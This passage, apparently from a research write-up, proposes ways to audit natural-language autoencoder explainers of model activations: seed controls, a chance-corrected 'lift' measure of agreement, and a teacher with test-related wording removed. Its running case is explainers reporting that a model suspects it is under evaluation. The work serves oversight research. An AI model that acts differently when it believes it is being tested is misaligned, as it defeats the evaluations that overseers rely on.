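| D | Claude | A plain description, with no mention of prediction or thinking | The prompt's influence |
| E | Claude | The facts from A's examples, rewritten as one paragraph | The format's influence |

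All five explainers should use the same target model, documents, token positions and later training, and each needs its own reconstructor. Explainer B is necessary because training can give different results by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that, in one case on Llama 3 8B, SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared only 30 per cent of their features. NLAs may vary less because they start from the same pretrained model. But if A and B often disagree, a disagreement between A and C is weak evidence of the teacher's influence.

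The two collections in *NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)* already provide some material for a smaller comparison, since they differ in format but share a target model and layer. A builder would have to use only the chat examples from the eight-bullet set, to match the other set. The eight-bullet design also adds up a separate reconstruction for each bullet, so both sets would need to use the same reconstruction method.

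Raw agreement isn't enough, because two explainers with the same habit will often agree. If each mentions a test for 80 per cent of activations regardless of their content, both will do so for 64 per cent. The auditor should divide the observed rate by the rate expected from chance:

lift = P(both mention it) / [P(first mentions it) · P(second mentions it)]

In this case the lift is 0.64/0.64, or 1, so the agreement provides no evidence. If each explainer mentions a test for 30 per cent of activations and both do so for 25 per cent, the lift is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, which means the two explainers are responding to something that differs between the activations. The auditor should calculate the lift separately for texts with the same layout, because otherwise it may show only that both explainers recognize multiple-choice questions.

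An explainer trained on plain descriptions may not mention the user's beliefs even when the activation contains information about them. Before treating the omission as evidence against a claim, the auditor should check that the explainer can report similar information in cases where the answer is known.

Even a high lift can reflect a bias that the teachers share. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and they may all associate an oddly neat scenario with a test. Each verbalizer would then learn to report suspicion of a test in response to the same cue. Šekrst and Geld point out a similar limit in SAE feature labels, which can predict when a feature is active but describe only something that correlates with what it does. The verbalizers also all start as copies of one target model, so their shared starting weights could lead them to the same explanation.

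One more explainer could help control for the teachers' shared assumptions. Its teacher would describe the same texts, but the builder would remove every reference to tests, suspicion and evaluation from the summaries before training the explainer on them. If the explainer began to mention tests during reconstruction training, for the same activations as the other explainers, the teachers' wording could not be the direct cause, though the verbalizer's weights still could be. If it never mentioned tests, the reason might be that the warm start made such phrases too rare for training to find.

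The main drawback is the extra compute. For a model the size of Gemma-3-27B, training all five explainers on reconstruction would take about a week on the hardware Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. A builder could shorten the training by stopping every run early, since Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs improved most in the first 100 iterations. The extra explainers also need to run only on the activations behind an important finding and on a set of comparison texts.
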